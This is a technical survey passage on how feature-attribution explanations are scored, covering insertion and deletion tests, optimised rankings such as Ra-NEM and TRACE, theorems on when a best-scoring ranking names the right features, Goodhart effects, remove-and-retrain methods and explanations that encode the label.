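Møller and colleagues repeated the main test on ConvNeXt with noise, zero and blur as replacement values, to see whether Ra-NEM's lead depends on that choice. Ra-NEM scored 0.429, 0.466 and 0.261 respectively, RISE scored 0.266, 0.267 and 0.198, and integrated gradients scored 0.138, 0.191 and 0.160. Ra-NEM ranked first and RISE second in all three cases, but Ra-NEM's lead over RISE was only 0.063 with blur, compared with 0.199 with zero.

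But Ra-NEM had trained on all three replacement values, and neither competitor had. The main test has the same weakness, because it uses zero for deletion and blur for insertion. For a fairer check in the appendix, Møller and colleagues trained separate versions for ConvNeXt on one replacement value each. The version trained only on noise scored 0.465, against 0.468 for the version trained on all three. If the scoring used zero and blur, as in the main test, the noise-only version did almost as well on replacement values it had not trained on. That is good evidence that Ra-NEM does not simply memorise the effect of a particular replacement value, though it covers only one model.

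### Ten metrics at once, or one explanation per metric

Training on many metrics could keep a method from overfitting to one. *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses ten. Six test the order of the features by deletion or insertion, and four compare the attribution values with changes in the model's output. For each image, it runs 14 existing explanation methods, removes near-duplicates, scores the rest on all ten metrics and discards any explanation that falls near the bottom on even one. A network learns to imitate the remaining explanations. Training then shifts gradually to a second objective, under which the summed attribution of a set of features should correlate with the drop in output when that set is removed. DeepFaith therefore uses the ten metrics to select training examples, and the second objective includes only this correlation.

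Guo and colleagues prove that an attribution which perfectly satisfied the second objective would be optimal on all ten metrics. The proof assumes that such an attribution exists, but often none can. Suppose "great" and "superb" are redundant in a review, so that deleting either one changes nothing but deleting both lowers the output by 0.6. Deleting "acting" lowers it by 0.1, whatever else is deleted. No set of values can then satisfy the objective, because "acting" would need both a larger value than "superb" and a smaller one. It would need a larger value because deleting it alone has more effect, and a smaller one because deleting "great" and "acting" lowers the output by only 0.1, while deleting "great" and "superb" lowers it by 0.6.

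In practice, DeepFaith had the best average rank over the ten metrics on all 12 combinations of model and dataset, with ties on two. It did this by scoring consistently well across the metrics. On retinal scans, for example, it came first on only one of the ten, but its average rank among 15 methods was 3.4. The theory explains little of this success. Training the network on the correlation objective alone gave a deletion area of 0.830 on the same scans, where lower is better. Training it on imitation alone gave 0.463, and using both gave 0.356.

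The test favours DeepFaith because it uses the same ten metrics that were used to filter DeepFaith's training examples. Two of the competitors, LIME and a sampling version of SHAP, also used only ten altered copies of each input, which is very few for an image of 196 patches. The detailed results for two of the 12 combinations are identical to the last digit, apparently because of a copying error, so one set is missing.

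*BEE* (Barkan, Elisha and colleagues, 2024) takes the opposite approach and produces a separate explanation for each metric. The method is related to integrated gradients, which needs a neutral reference to start from. Researchers disagree about whether that reference should be a constant, a blur, noise or something else. BEE learns by trial and error which type leads to the best score on a chosen metric. For a new image, it then draws eight references, computes a heatmap from each and keeps the heatmap that scores best on the metric. BEE changes only the reference used to compute the explanation and leaves the metric's usual replacement value in place.

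BEE beat every competitor on all eight metrics that Barkan and colleagues tried. On the ResNet101 model, its deletion area was 11.2%, against 13.2% for the next best method. However, BEE was trained and its heatmap selected separately for each metric, whereas each competitor was scored on all eight with the same heatmap. The reference that most often gave the best heatmap also differed between metrics. It was uniform random noise for deletion, in 51% of cases, and noise centred on the original values for insertion, in 41%. The best explanation of the same prediction therefore depends on which curve the researcher wants to improve.

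### How far a high score carries over

TRACE provides the clearest test of whether gains on one metric transfer to another, because a weak search is unlikely to explain a poor result. Wang and Wang optimised rankings for one version of the score and tested them on another. Rankings optimised for the raw class score, which a classifier computes before converting it to a probability, scored 24.98 when measured on probabilities with ResNet-18. Rankings optimised for probabilities scored 31.69 and Grad-CAM scored 16.24, so much of the advantage over Grad-CAM remained.

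Rankings optimised only for deletion, which makes the output fall fast by removing the most important patches first, did very poorly on insertion, where Wang and Wang deleted the least important patches first. The output should have stayed high but dropped quickly, so the patches ranked lowest did matter. Rankings optimised to keep the output high did well on both tests. This is probably because deleting almost anything that makes the image look strange will lower the output, which improves the deletion score, whereas far fewer rankings can keep the output high as most of the image disappears. Wang and Wang therefore advise against using the deletion score alone and prefer the difference between the deletion and insertion areas.

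This fits the results of the other searches. Zhou and Shah, and Møller and colleagues, optimised insertion and deletion together, and their explanations also did well on closely related scores. Nearly all of those scores are still computed by querying the same model with parts of the input missing, so they would share any error this causes. The noise and randomised-weight tests of Ra-NEM are exceptions, but they check for stability and dependence on the model, not whether the top-ranked pixels are the right ones. Only Zhou and Shah's text experiments test whether an optimised explanation finds the right inputs when all the correct answers are known. They did this by planting clues in the text, and the search was ahead on one of the six types of clue. Neither Møller and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues report a test of this kind.

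## When does the best-scoring ranking name the right inputs?

Even if a search finds the ranking with the highest insertion area, its top features may not be the ones that matter most to the model. One reasonable standard is that the top feature should be the best single feature, the top two the best pair, and so on for every size. Møller and colleagues give a condition under which the ranking with the highest insertion area meets this standard. Simple models satisfy the condition, but it can fail when features overlap or work together.

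### Nested best sets

Write *v*(*S*) for the model's output when only the features in *S* are present and replacement values stand in for the rest. Let *B*ₙ be the set of *n* features with the highest output, and let *L* be the number of features. The condition, which Møller and colleagues call monotonicity, is that each best set contains the one before it:

$$B_1\subset B_2\subset\dots\subset B_L .$$

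The proof takes four steps:

1. The insertion area of an order is the average of *v*(top *n* features) for *n* from 1 to *L*. The empty input gives the same output for every order, so leaving it out changes no comparison.
2. The top *n* features of any order are just one of the possible sets of that size, so their output is at most *v*(*B*ₙ). No order can therefore have an area above the average of *v*(*B*₁), …, *v*(*B*_L).
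3. If the best sets are nested, we can rank the features by when they join. The top *n* features are then exactly *B*ₙ, and the order reaches the limit.
4. An order that reaches the limit cannot fall short at any size, because no other size could make up the loss. So every order with the largest area has a best set at the top, whatever the size.

If the best sets of each size are not nested, the same inequality shows that no ranking can reach the limit. Even the best-scoring ranking then has a top set of some size that is not the best set of that size. If several sets tie for best, a ranking can reach the limit as long as we can pick one best set of each size so that the chosen sets are nested.

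Additive models always satisfy the condition, because each feature contributes a fixed amount regardless of which others are present. The best *n* features are therefore the *n* with the largest contributions, and the best *n* + 1 are those same features plus the one with the next-largest contribution.

The condition also holds for some models that are not additive. Logistic regression adds up the features' contributions and passes the sum through an S-shaped curve to get a probability. The effect of one feature on the probability depends on the others, because the curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. But the curve always rises, so the set with the largest sum still has the highest output. Hama and colleagues prove that ranking by Shapley value gives the best insertion order for any increasing function of an additive model, and that ranking by integrated gradients does too if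 the function is differentiable. An interaction therefore breaks the condition only if it changes which set is best.

Møller and colleagues extend their result to deletion, but they define the deletion curve by removing the least important features first, which is the insertion test run backwards. The standard deletion test needs a separate condition, that the sets whose removal lowers the output most are nested.

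### Three features and three orders

Suppose a model reads three features and gives these outputs when only some of them are present:

| Present | none | *a* | *b* | *c* | *a*, *b* | *a*, *c* | *b*, *c* | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 1 |

The best single feature is *a*, but the best pair is *b* and *c*, so the best sets are not nested. No order can put *a* first and also have the best pair in its top two places. Features *b* and *c* are interchangeable, which leaves three distinct orders to compare. Each area below is the average of the three outputs, one taken after each feature is added or removed.

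| Order | Insertion area (high is better) | Deletion area (low is better) | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b*, *c* | 0.750 | 0.483 | 0.267 |
| *b*, *c*, *a* | 0.817 | 0.417 | 0.400 |
| *b*, *a*, *c* | 0.717 | 0.383 | 0.333 |

The best insertion order puts *a* last. Its outputs are 0.50, 0.95 and 1, which is 0.10 lower at the first step and 0.30 higher at the second than when starting with *a*. A search that always added the feature giving the highest immediate output would start with *a* and score 0.750. The limit from the proof is (0.60 + 0.95 + 1)/3 = 0.85, which no order reaches.

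The best deletion order is *b*, *a*, *c*. Removing *b* first leaves *a* and *c*, with an output of 0.65. Removing *a* next lowers the output to 0.50, whereas removing *c* next would lower it only to 0.60. The best sets to delete are nested, since *b* is a best single feature to remove and *a* and *b* are a best pair. The deletion order is therefore right at every step for deletion, although the insertion order is not right at every step for insertion.

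A formula from Hama and colleagues explains why inserting *a* first scores so badly. It splits the output into the effect of each feature alone plus corrections for features that are present together. Here *a* and *b* together give 0.65, which is 0.45 less than the sum of their separate outputs, and the same is true of *a* and *c*. For *b* and *c* the correction is only −0.05. Each correction applies from the step when the last feature in its group is inserted until the end of the curve. In the order *a*, *b*, *c*, the correction for *a* and *b* therefore lowers two of the three outputs, while in the order *b*, *c*, *a*, both large corrections lower only the last output.

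Which of the three orders is right depends on the purpose. If the model can be shown only one feature, the best choice is *a*. The best small set for nearly reproducing the full output is *b* and *c*. Removing either *b* or *c* also lowers the output most, by 0.35, compared with only 0.05 for *a*. A claim that *a* is "the most important feature" can be judged true or false only once its author has said which of these criteria it uses.

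The same split can occur with images. Hama and colleagues describe an insertion test that starts from a blurred photograph and shows that the classification depends on many pixels. A deletion test would show that only a few pixels matter if it replaced pixels with those of an adversarial image, which differs from the original in a few pixels chosen to change the class. Hama and colleagues consider both results correct because the tests address different issues.

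### Redundant features

Redundancy causes a different problem. Suppose a review contains the synonyms "great" and "superb" along with the word "moving". The model outputs 0.60 if the review has either synonym or both, and "moving" always adds 0.20. The full review gets 0.80, and it still gets 0.80 if just one synonym is removed.

Occlusion would therefore give both synonyms 0 and "moving" 0.20, which ranks the weakest of the three words first. The best insertion order is great, moving, superb, with an area of 0.733. The best sets are nested, since "great" is a best single word and "great" with "moving" is a best pair, so the theorem applies and the top *n* words are a best set for every *n*. Yet "superb" comes last, below a word with a third of its effect, although the model treats it exactly like "great". The order correctly shows that "superb" adds nothing once "great" is present, but someone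 who read it as a list of what the model responds to would wrongly conclude that the model ignores "superb".

The best-scoring order under deletion is "great", "superb", "moving", with an area of 0.333. It puts the two synonyms together at the top, which may look more sensible, but now the nesting condition fails because the best pair to remove doesn't include the best single word. The best single word is "moving", which lowers the output to 0.60, and the best pair is "great" and "superb", which lowers it to 0.20. The order starts with "great", even though removing it alone doesn't change the output, because removing "superb" next causes a large drop.

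Features that only work together can make every order poor at some size. *General Bounds for Incremental Maximization* (Bernstein, Disser and Groß, 2017) gives an example from network design, where a route made of two links carries nothing until both links exist. Similarly, suppose a model has two features that give an output of 1 together and 0 separately, and a third that gives 0.50 alone and adds nothing to the pair. Every order then falls 0.50 short of the best set at some size. An order that starts with the third feature reaches only 0.50 with two features, when 1 is possible, and an order that starts with either of the others gives 0 with one feature, when 0.50 is possible.

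### Ranking by an additive approximation

Shapley values and similar methods do not search over orders, but they are closely connected to the insertion test. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that these methods rank features optimally for a simplified version of the model. The result covers semi-values, which score a feature by its average effect when it joins a set of other features. Semi-values such as the Shapley value and the Banzhaf value differ in how much weight they give to sets of each size.

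Suppose we run the model on every subset of the features and fit an additive function to the outputs by weighted least squares. The semi-values differ from the features' fitted contributions only by a constant added to every feature, so both give the same ranking. By the argument for additive models, this ranking has the largest insertion area for the fitted function. It can be wrong for the real model only because the fitted function differs from that model.

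In the three-feature example the approximation works well enough. The Shapley values are 0.367 for *b* and *c* and 0.267 for *a*, which gives the best insertion order. Hama and colleagues construct a case where it fails. Three features raise the output by 3, 2 and 1 on their own, but the effects of the first two overlap by, say, 1.5, so together they raise it by only 3.5. The Shapley value splits the overlap equally, giving 2.25, 1.25 and 1, so the order is 1, 2, 3. The order 1, 3, 2 has a larger insertion area because it postpones the overlap to the last step. Its outputs over the three steps sum to 11.5, compared with 11 for the Shapley order. Hama and colleagues consider the Shapley value and the area reasonable proxies for each other that weight interactions differently, and they do not treat the disagreement as an error in either measure.

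Li and colleagues prove that Shapley values alone cannot determine the best insertion order. For any model with at least three features, they can add a function that leaves every Shapley value unchanged but moves the best order into a different group of orders. They also give two functions of four features for which the Shapley order is the best possible insertion order. When they add the two functions together, the Shapley order of the sum is the worst of all 24 possible orders. The same could happen to anyone who explains a combined model by adding up the attributions of its parts. However, Li and colleagues found this example by random search, and its outputs jump erratically as features are added, so it doesn't show that such reversals are common.

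Their experiments are more informative about ordinary models. They trained tree-based models on 12 tabular datasets and compared semi-values with alternatives that fit the additive function differently, for example by penalising large errors more heavily. The best alternative had a higher insertion area than the best semi-value on ten of the 12 datasets. The difference was substantial on one of these (27.27 against 24.53) but around 1% or less on several, and no single method was best on every dataset. Every method assigns one number per feature, and Li and colleagues do not report the best possible order, so the results do not show how much the additive form itself reduces the insertion area.

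For attributions read as predictions, You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts*, give lower bounds on that cost. They measure the error of a set of scores α on a subset *S* of features as

$$\left|\,v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\alpha_i\,\right| ,$$

and add it up over all subsets. They then consider a function that is the sum of two products of yes-or-no features, with a third of the features appearing in both products. No choice of scores brings the total error to zero, and in their calculations the smallest possible total grew roughly exponentially with the number of features. If a score can belong to a group of features, one score per product is enough for zero error.

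Some of this growth reflects the number of subsets, which doubles with each new feature. For example, if a model's output is a single product of ten features, all present, deleting any of them lowers the output from 1 to 0. If each feature gets a score of 0.2, the average error over all possible deletions is only about 0.25. But in the simplest case, deleting one feature, the scores predict a drop of 0.2 when the true drop is 1, and the average hides this large error. The order of the features is still correct, since all ten are interchangeable.

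### What complete and linear attributions cannot reveal

People also use attributions to answer questions that involve no removal at all, such as whether a slightly higher value of a feature would raise the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large class of methods can be useless for this. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

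- A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its average output on a reference distribution, which may be a single reference input.
- A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution is what it would get from its own function alone.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Suppose a model with one feature, blood pressure, predicts a risk of 0.3 at a reference value and 0.8 at a patient's value. Completeness requires the attribution to be 0.5, the difference between the two predictions. Because the attribution depends only on these two predictions, it doesn't show whether the model's curve is rising, flat or falling near the patient's value.

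Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to many features. For any behaviour near the input and any attribution value, they construct a model that has both. The model follows the chosen behaviour near the input but changes farther away, in a way that alters the attribution without affecting the behaviour nearby. So no rule based only on the attribution can reliably tell two kinds of local behaviour apart. If the rule recognises one kind with a guaranteed probability *p*, its guaranteed probability of recognising the other is at most 1 − *p*, which random guessing can also achieve.

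The theorem applies only to classes of models flexible enough to bend in this way, which include ordinary neural networks but exclude linear models, and only when the reference distribution includes values away from the input. It is also a worst-case result, so a method could fail on a few contrived models and still work on most real ones. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of several standard datasets and compared the attributions with how the output changed when they varied one feature at a time. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at identifying both which direction of change raises the output and whether the output is sensitive to the feature. Simple gradients and LIME could do better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image tests changed single pixels, so they provide little evidence about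 larger regions.

An order that maximises insertion area need not be complete or linear, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. It has a similar limitation, though, because the insertion test uses only the model's outputs for inputs in which each feature is either intact or replaced. Two models that agree on all of these inputs get the same best order, even if they respond very differently to small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the exact question and then running the model repeatedly on inputs that test it. The deletion and insertion tests already do this for the question of what happens when features are removed.

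### Faithful, stable and complete

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, argue that no ranking can have three desirable properties when features are correlated. They consider the overall importance of a feature to a model, such as its average absolute SHAP value over a dataset, and many models produced by training repeatedly on the same task. Their definitions are:

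- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever that model's attribution for the first is larger.
- A ranking is stable if it is the same for every model.
- A ranking is complete if it orders every pair of features, with no ties.

The proof also assumes that, for two correlated features such as income and debt-to-income ratio, training can produce one model with a larger attribution for income and another with a larger attribution for the ratio. A complete ranking has to put one feature first. A stable ranking uses the same order for both models, so it contradicts one model's attributions and is not faithful. The proof is correct, and Caraker and colleagues have also checked it in the proof-checking language Lean.

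The theorem does not rule out a correct ranking for a particular trained model, so it is narrower than the paper's subtitle, "No Feature Ranking Is Faithful, Stable, and Complete Under Collinearity", might suggest. Stability here is about whether the ranking stays the same when the model is retrained. For one fixed model, a ranking that follows its attributions is faithful and, unless two attributions are equal, complete. If one training run leads a model to rely on "great" and another leads it to rely on "superb", the two models can have different rankings that are each correct.

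Faithfulness also has a weaker meaning in this theorem than elsewhere. A ranking counts as faithful if it agrees with the attribution values, even if those values describe the model inaccurately. The theorem therefore doesn't help in choosing between attribution methods or between insertion and deletion.

Correlation matters here only as a reason to expect retrained models to disagree. Caraker and colleagues show that if two features are exactly symmetric and training treats them alike, each ranks higher half the time. In their synthetic tests, single-model rankings of correlated features flipped less often, in 16–19% of comparisons. Averaging the attributions of 25 models reduced this to 3–4%. They also found some instability in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

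Caraker and colleagues propose giving up completeness and reporting a tie when the average attributions of two features do not clearly differ. Their classification of possible methods leaves out rankings with probabilities or confidence intervals, which can express the same uncertainty. A tie is appropriate when describing the kind of model that training tends to produce, but in an explanation of one deployed model, it could hide that this model relies on income and hardly uses the ratio.

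### Is one imperfect ranking still useful?

Møller and colleagues accept that nested best sets are unrealistic for many models, but say Ra-NEM can run without them because it looks for an order whose top features reproduce the output well across all set sizes. They also point out that anyone who shows a single heatmap has already chosen one order. The alternative would be a separate map for every number of features, or thousands of maps for a photograph.

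How much a single ranking loses depends on how the features combine. Planners who build infrastructure piece by piece face a problem with the same structure, because they want the first *n* pieces to be nearly as good as the best possible *n* pieces, for every *n*. In *Incremental Submodular Maximization*, Bienkowski, Blikstad and colleagues (2026) study the case where an extra piece never does harm and its gain never grows as other pieces are added. Redundant features behave like this. They prove that some order always achieves at least 73% of the best possible value at every size, and that no method can guarantee more than 80%. Always adding the piece with the largest immediate gain guarantees 63%. Bernstein and colleagues prove a guarantee of 38% for a wider class, in which the value of pieces can overlap in more complicated ways but never comes only from their combination.

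These guarantees do not carry over directly to neural networks. A word such as "dull" can lower the output for a positive review, and some words work only in combination, as in "not bad". The order with the guarantee also may not have the largest insertion area. Still, the results show that the damage is limited when features only overlap, whereas features that work only in combination can remove any guarantee. On images of 16 patches, where Wang and Wang's TRACE almost reached its upper limit, committing to one order lowered the score very little.

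A ranking can preserve most of the output and still rank the wrong features highest. In the three-feature example, the best insertion order achieves at least 83% of the best possible output at every size, but it puts *b* first even though the best single feature is *a*. This may not matter to someone who wants a small set of inputs that reproduces a prediction, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether the model relies on a particular input, such as a surgical marking in a skin photograph.

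When there are few features, the loss is easy to measure. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, so a computer can run the model on all of them and compare the top *n* features with the best set of each size. If each best set contains the smaller ones, researchers can report the ranking alone. Otherwise, they can use the same runs to report the best single feature, the best pair and the groups that work only together alongside the ranking.

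## Can a score rise without the explanation getting better?

If Goodhart's law applies to feature rankings, a high comprehensiveness score is a sign of an accurate ranking only as long as nobody has tuned the methods to that score. Tuning favors whatever raises the score, so if some tricks raise it more than accuracy does, the top-scoring rankings will no longer be the most accurate. Researchers have found two main sources of such tricks. A model may treat inputs with many features removed differently from ordinary ones, and an explanation may reveal the answer through its choice of features.

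### A model that behaves differently on masked text

A review without its top-ranked words does not look like a normal review, and neither does a list of those words alone. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, used this difference to raise a model's scores without improving its explanations. They built a wrapper around an existing text classifier as follows:

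1. From each training text they made two more, one with only the top 10% of words and one with everything else.
2. They trained a second network to recognise which of the three kinds of text it receives and, for the two shortened kinds, which class the classifier had predicted for the full text.
3. The wrapper sends ordinary text to the original classifier and returns its output unchanged. For the top words alone it returns a probability of 1 for the predicted class, and for the remaining words it returns 0.

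In the paper's example, a classifier gives "I like this movie. The acting is great." a 0.7 probability of being positive. Removing the top-ranked words lowers the probability to 0.4, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. With the wrapper, removing them lowers it to 0, so comprehensiveness is 0.7, the highest possible value for this prediction. The table shows the average comprehensiveness on ERASER's film reviews.

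| Explanation | Original model | Wrapped model |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The classifier's accuracy on ordinary reviews did not change. But random words scored higher on the wrapped model than LIME did on the original one, and LIME fell from first to third place. Sufficiency rose much less because the original model was already 85.8% confident on average when given only the top words.

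This experiment shows that a model's behaviour on shortened texts can change the score even when its predictions and explanations for ordinary texts stay the same. A higher comprehensiveness score is therefore weak evidence that one model has better explanations than another. The scores are still correct for the wrapped model, because its output drops sharply when the chosen words are removed. Hsia and colleagues changed the model and not the explanations, so they did not show that optimising the explanations of a fixed model fails. Zhou and Shah kept the model fixed and found little overfitting in their beam-search explanations of short texts.

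### Optimising explanations of a fixed model

There is now evidence from images that optimisation can go wrong even when the model stays fixed. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) adjusted masks for each photograph to maximise the insertion score. Their method, Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO), uses five nested masks that keep between 10% and 90% of the image, and averages them into a single ranking. On the classifier ResNet50, EQO scored 0.849, while the best of 11 established methods scored 0.566.

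They then tested whether the top pixels raised the output through the same internal features as the original prediction. A late layer of the network has 2,048 channels, each responding to a particular kind of visual pattern. For each photograph, they switched off the channels that mattered most to the prediction, one at a time, until the output fell by half. They repeated the insertion test with those channels off. Eight established methods kept only 38% to 46% of their insertion scores, but EQO kept 82%. Switching off the same number of random channels hardly affected any method's score. EQO's pixels therefore raised the output largely through features that the original prediction had not depended on.

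In another test, Zhang and McMillan replaced the photograph with an all-black image and optimised the masks for a chosen class. The classifier then predicted that class in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the network. A black image contains no evidence for any class, so the masking must have created the pattern that the classifier recognised.

EQO also had the worst deletion area of all the methods on ResNet50, 0.207, so a researcher who looked at both tests might have noticed a problem. Subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area would not have revealed it, because EQO scores 0.642 on that measure and the best established method, Grad-CAM, scores 0.424.

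Zhang and McMillan's remedy, ClipGrad, blocks any optimisation step that would move an internal activation further from its value for the original photograph. The stricter version reduced EQO's insertion area to 0.590, which is still higher than any established method's, but cut its lead over the best of them by more than 90%. The success rate on black images dropped to 0.1%, and only 42% of the score remained when the important channels were removed.

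This is the most direct evidence that Goodhart's law applies to a fixed model, but it has limits. Setting channels to zero can put a network into an unnatural state. A similar test on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, did not distinguish EQO from two ordinary methods. Zhang and McMillan optimised only the insertion score and replaced pixels with plain colours or blur. They note that more realistic replacements might leave less to exploit.

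A ranking may score well for the wrong reasons even without being optimised. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong attribution that Poppi and colleagues used to outperform leading methods on existing metrics.

### Why unfamiliar inputs matter

The usual explanation of the out-of-distribution problem comes from Hooker and colleagues (2019), who argued that a drop in output after features are deleted is ambiguous, because the model may have lost information or the input may have become strange. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) reply in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that there is no such ambiguity for a single trained model, because replacing the features caused the change in output.

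They also point out that people expect an explanation to reflect what a model has learned from its data, but if the model never saw masked text in training, its response to masked text depends partly on accidents such as the random starting values of its weights. Suppose a classifier learns the sentiment of single words and outputs 0.9 for "superb". An explanation measures the word's importance by how much the output drops when a mask token replaces it. If the model happens to output 0.5 for the mask token, "superb" gets an importance of 0.4. If a model from another training run outputs 0.8 for the mask token, "superb" gets only 0.1, even though both models may treat every real word identically.

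Hase and colleagues therefore train the model itself on masked inputs. For each training text, they add a copy with the same label that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. The model learns what the remaining words imply about the label, so its answers on masked text are based on training data. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six text datasets.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) takes the same approach. It notes that even models trained to fill in masked words usually see only 12% or 15% of the words masked, while a deletion test may mask all of them, and it adds a statistical check that the masked inputs still resemble the training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of changing the input and the model's training covered those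 changes.

This remedy tests the same model that is in use, but only people who control the training can apply it. Someone who has to explain an existing model must either accept responses it was not trained to give or test a different model.

### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues' ROAR (remove and retrain) tests a new model rather than the one being explained. A researcher computes attributions for all the training and test images, replaces a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels in each image, and trains a new model on the altered training images. If the new model has low accuracy on the altered test images, the ranking gets a good score. Sarpong and Commey consider ROAR one of the more defensible criteria because it controls for unfamiliar inputs. But each share tested requires a full training run, so researchers have used ROAR only at small scale.

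Hsia and colleagues object that ROAR tests a retrained model rather than the one being explained. Suppose a model relies entirely on "great", and every review that contains "great" also contains "superb". Deleting "great" changes this model's output, but a new model trained without "great" can learn to use "superb" instead and be just as accurate. A correct ranking, which puts "great" first, then gets a poor ROAR score. ROAR measures how much information about the label remains in the data after deletion, which may not reflect the inputs the original model used.

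ROAR scores can also rise when an explanation uses no information about the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing half of each image in a collection of bird photographs. A retrained model was still 71% accurate after they removed random pixels, but only 28% accurate after they removed one random rectangle, because a large gap hides more of the bird. Neither choice uses any information about the model, but the rectangle gets a much better ROAR score.

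A version for a 2026 workshop tested the same effect on real attributions by blurring them. Blurring uses only the attribution, so it cannot add information about the model. Yet a Gaussian blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and a filter that spreads high values to neighbouring pixels improved it in 74. A better ROAR score is therefore not enough to conclude that a method has extracted more information about the model. The blurred rankings may still have been more accurate, because smoothing a noisy attribution could bring its ranking closer to the truth if important pixels lie close together.

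*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) tested ROAR against rankings of known relative quality. The study made six versions of an established explanation by adding increasing amounts of noise, and a good metric should order them from least to most noisy. The paper's own metric, also called F-Fidelity, fine-tunes one copy of the model on randomly masked inputs and then removes no more of an input than was masked during fine-tuning. It uses the same copy for every explanation method, so it needs much less computation than ROAR.

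The table shows how well each metric recovered the correct order of the Grad-CAM versions when the most important pixels were removed first. A value of 1 means the correct order, and −1 means the exact reverse.

| Image collection | Ordinary deletion | ROAR | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | −0.81 | −0.99 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 |

On CIFAR-100, ROAR almost completely reversed the correct order, and ordinary deletion did only slightly better. When the least important pixels were removed first, all three metrics recovered the correct order on both datasets. Ordinary deletion also gave the correct order for short film-review sentences, so fine-tuning could not improve on it there. The need for retraining therefore depends on the data and the test. The comparison assumes that the explanation was good before noise was added. It is also easier to distinguish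 six levels of noise than two competitive methods. F-Fidelity also tests an altered copy of the model, so Hsia and colleagues' objection still applies, although fine-tuning changes a model less than training a new one does.

### Explanations that give away the answer

Suppose an explainer may show only one character of each review, and it shows a full stop if the model's prediction is positive and a comma if it is negative. Anyone who knows this code can recover every prediction, even though the punctuation did not affect any of them. Hsia and colleagues use this example to illustrate an encoding explanation, which conveys the prediction through the choice of features rather than their content.

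Such codes can arise by accident. Some methods train two networks together: a selector, which picks a few features of each input, and a predictor, which predicts the label from those features. Training rewards both networks for correct predictions, so they can develop a code. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found this in one such method, L2X. When L2X could select only one pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, its predictor identified the digit with 96% accuracy. One pixel's brightness cannot distinguish ten digits. The selector had identified the digit and encoded it in the pixel's position.

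Retraining can create a similar leak. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) explains that a model retrained for ROAR can learn the label from the shape of the missing region. If an accurate ranking removes a bird and leaves a bird-shaped hole, accuracy stays high, so the ranking gets a poor score. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) separates the information in the pixel values from the information in the mask. It proposes ROAD (remove and debias), which fills the gaps with noisy estimates of the missing pixels to make the hole harder to detect. Blurring the attributions still improved ROAD scores in 76 and 78 of Song and colleagues' 81 comparisons.

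#### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a general definition. Let *v* be a set of features, *a* their values in a particular input, and *E*ᵥ = 1 the event that the explainer selects exactly this set. An explanation encodes if, for some share of inputs, the fact of the selection adds information about the label *y*:

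$$q(y\mid x_v=a,\;E_v=1)\neq q(y\mid x_v=a).$$

In the punctuation example, a review that contains a full stop might be positive half the time, but a review for which the explainer selected the full stop is always positive. An explainer that always selects the same features cannot encode, because its choice carries no information. The definition applies to explaining either data or a model, but for a model, *y* is the model's output instead of the true label.

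The definition also covers a less obvious case, which Jethani and colleagues illustrate with patients who have chest pain. If a blood test for heart injury is abnormal, a heart scan helps to predict whether the patient will survive. Otherwise, a chest X-ray may be more useful. An explainer that shows the relevant scan but never the blood test looks reasonable, but it leaves out why that scan was selected.

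Puli and colleagues use a simple version of this case in their proofs. Features *a* and *b* (the scans) and *c* (the blood test) are independent and equal 0 or 1 with equal probability. If *c* = 1, the label matches *a* 90% of the time, and if *c* = 0, it matches *b* 90% of the time. Someone who knows only the value of *a* can predict the label with 70% accuracy, which rises to 90% if they also know that the explainer selected *a* because *c* = 1. An explanation that shows only the relevant scan therefore encodes information about the label in its choice of scan.

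#### How the scores treat encoding

The table compares four explanations of this example, with scores calculated from the exact probabilities. The ROAR column gives the accuracy of a model retrained on the remaining features.

| Features shown | Encodes? | ROAR (low is better) | EVAL-X (high is better) | STRIPE-X (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c* and the relevant one of *a* and *b* | No | 50% | −0.33 | −0.33 |
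| Only the relevant one of *a* and *b* | Yes | 50% | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| Always *a* | No | 70% | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Always *c* | No | 70% | −0.69 | −0.69 |

ROAR gives the encoding explanation a perfect score because, once the relevant scan is gone, the remaining features predict the label no better than chance, whether or not *c* is among them. Puli and colleagues prove that the same happens with FRESH, which in their formulation cuts the selected features out of the input instead of masking them.

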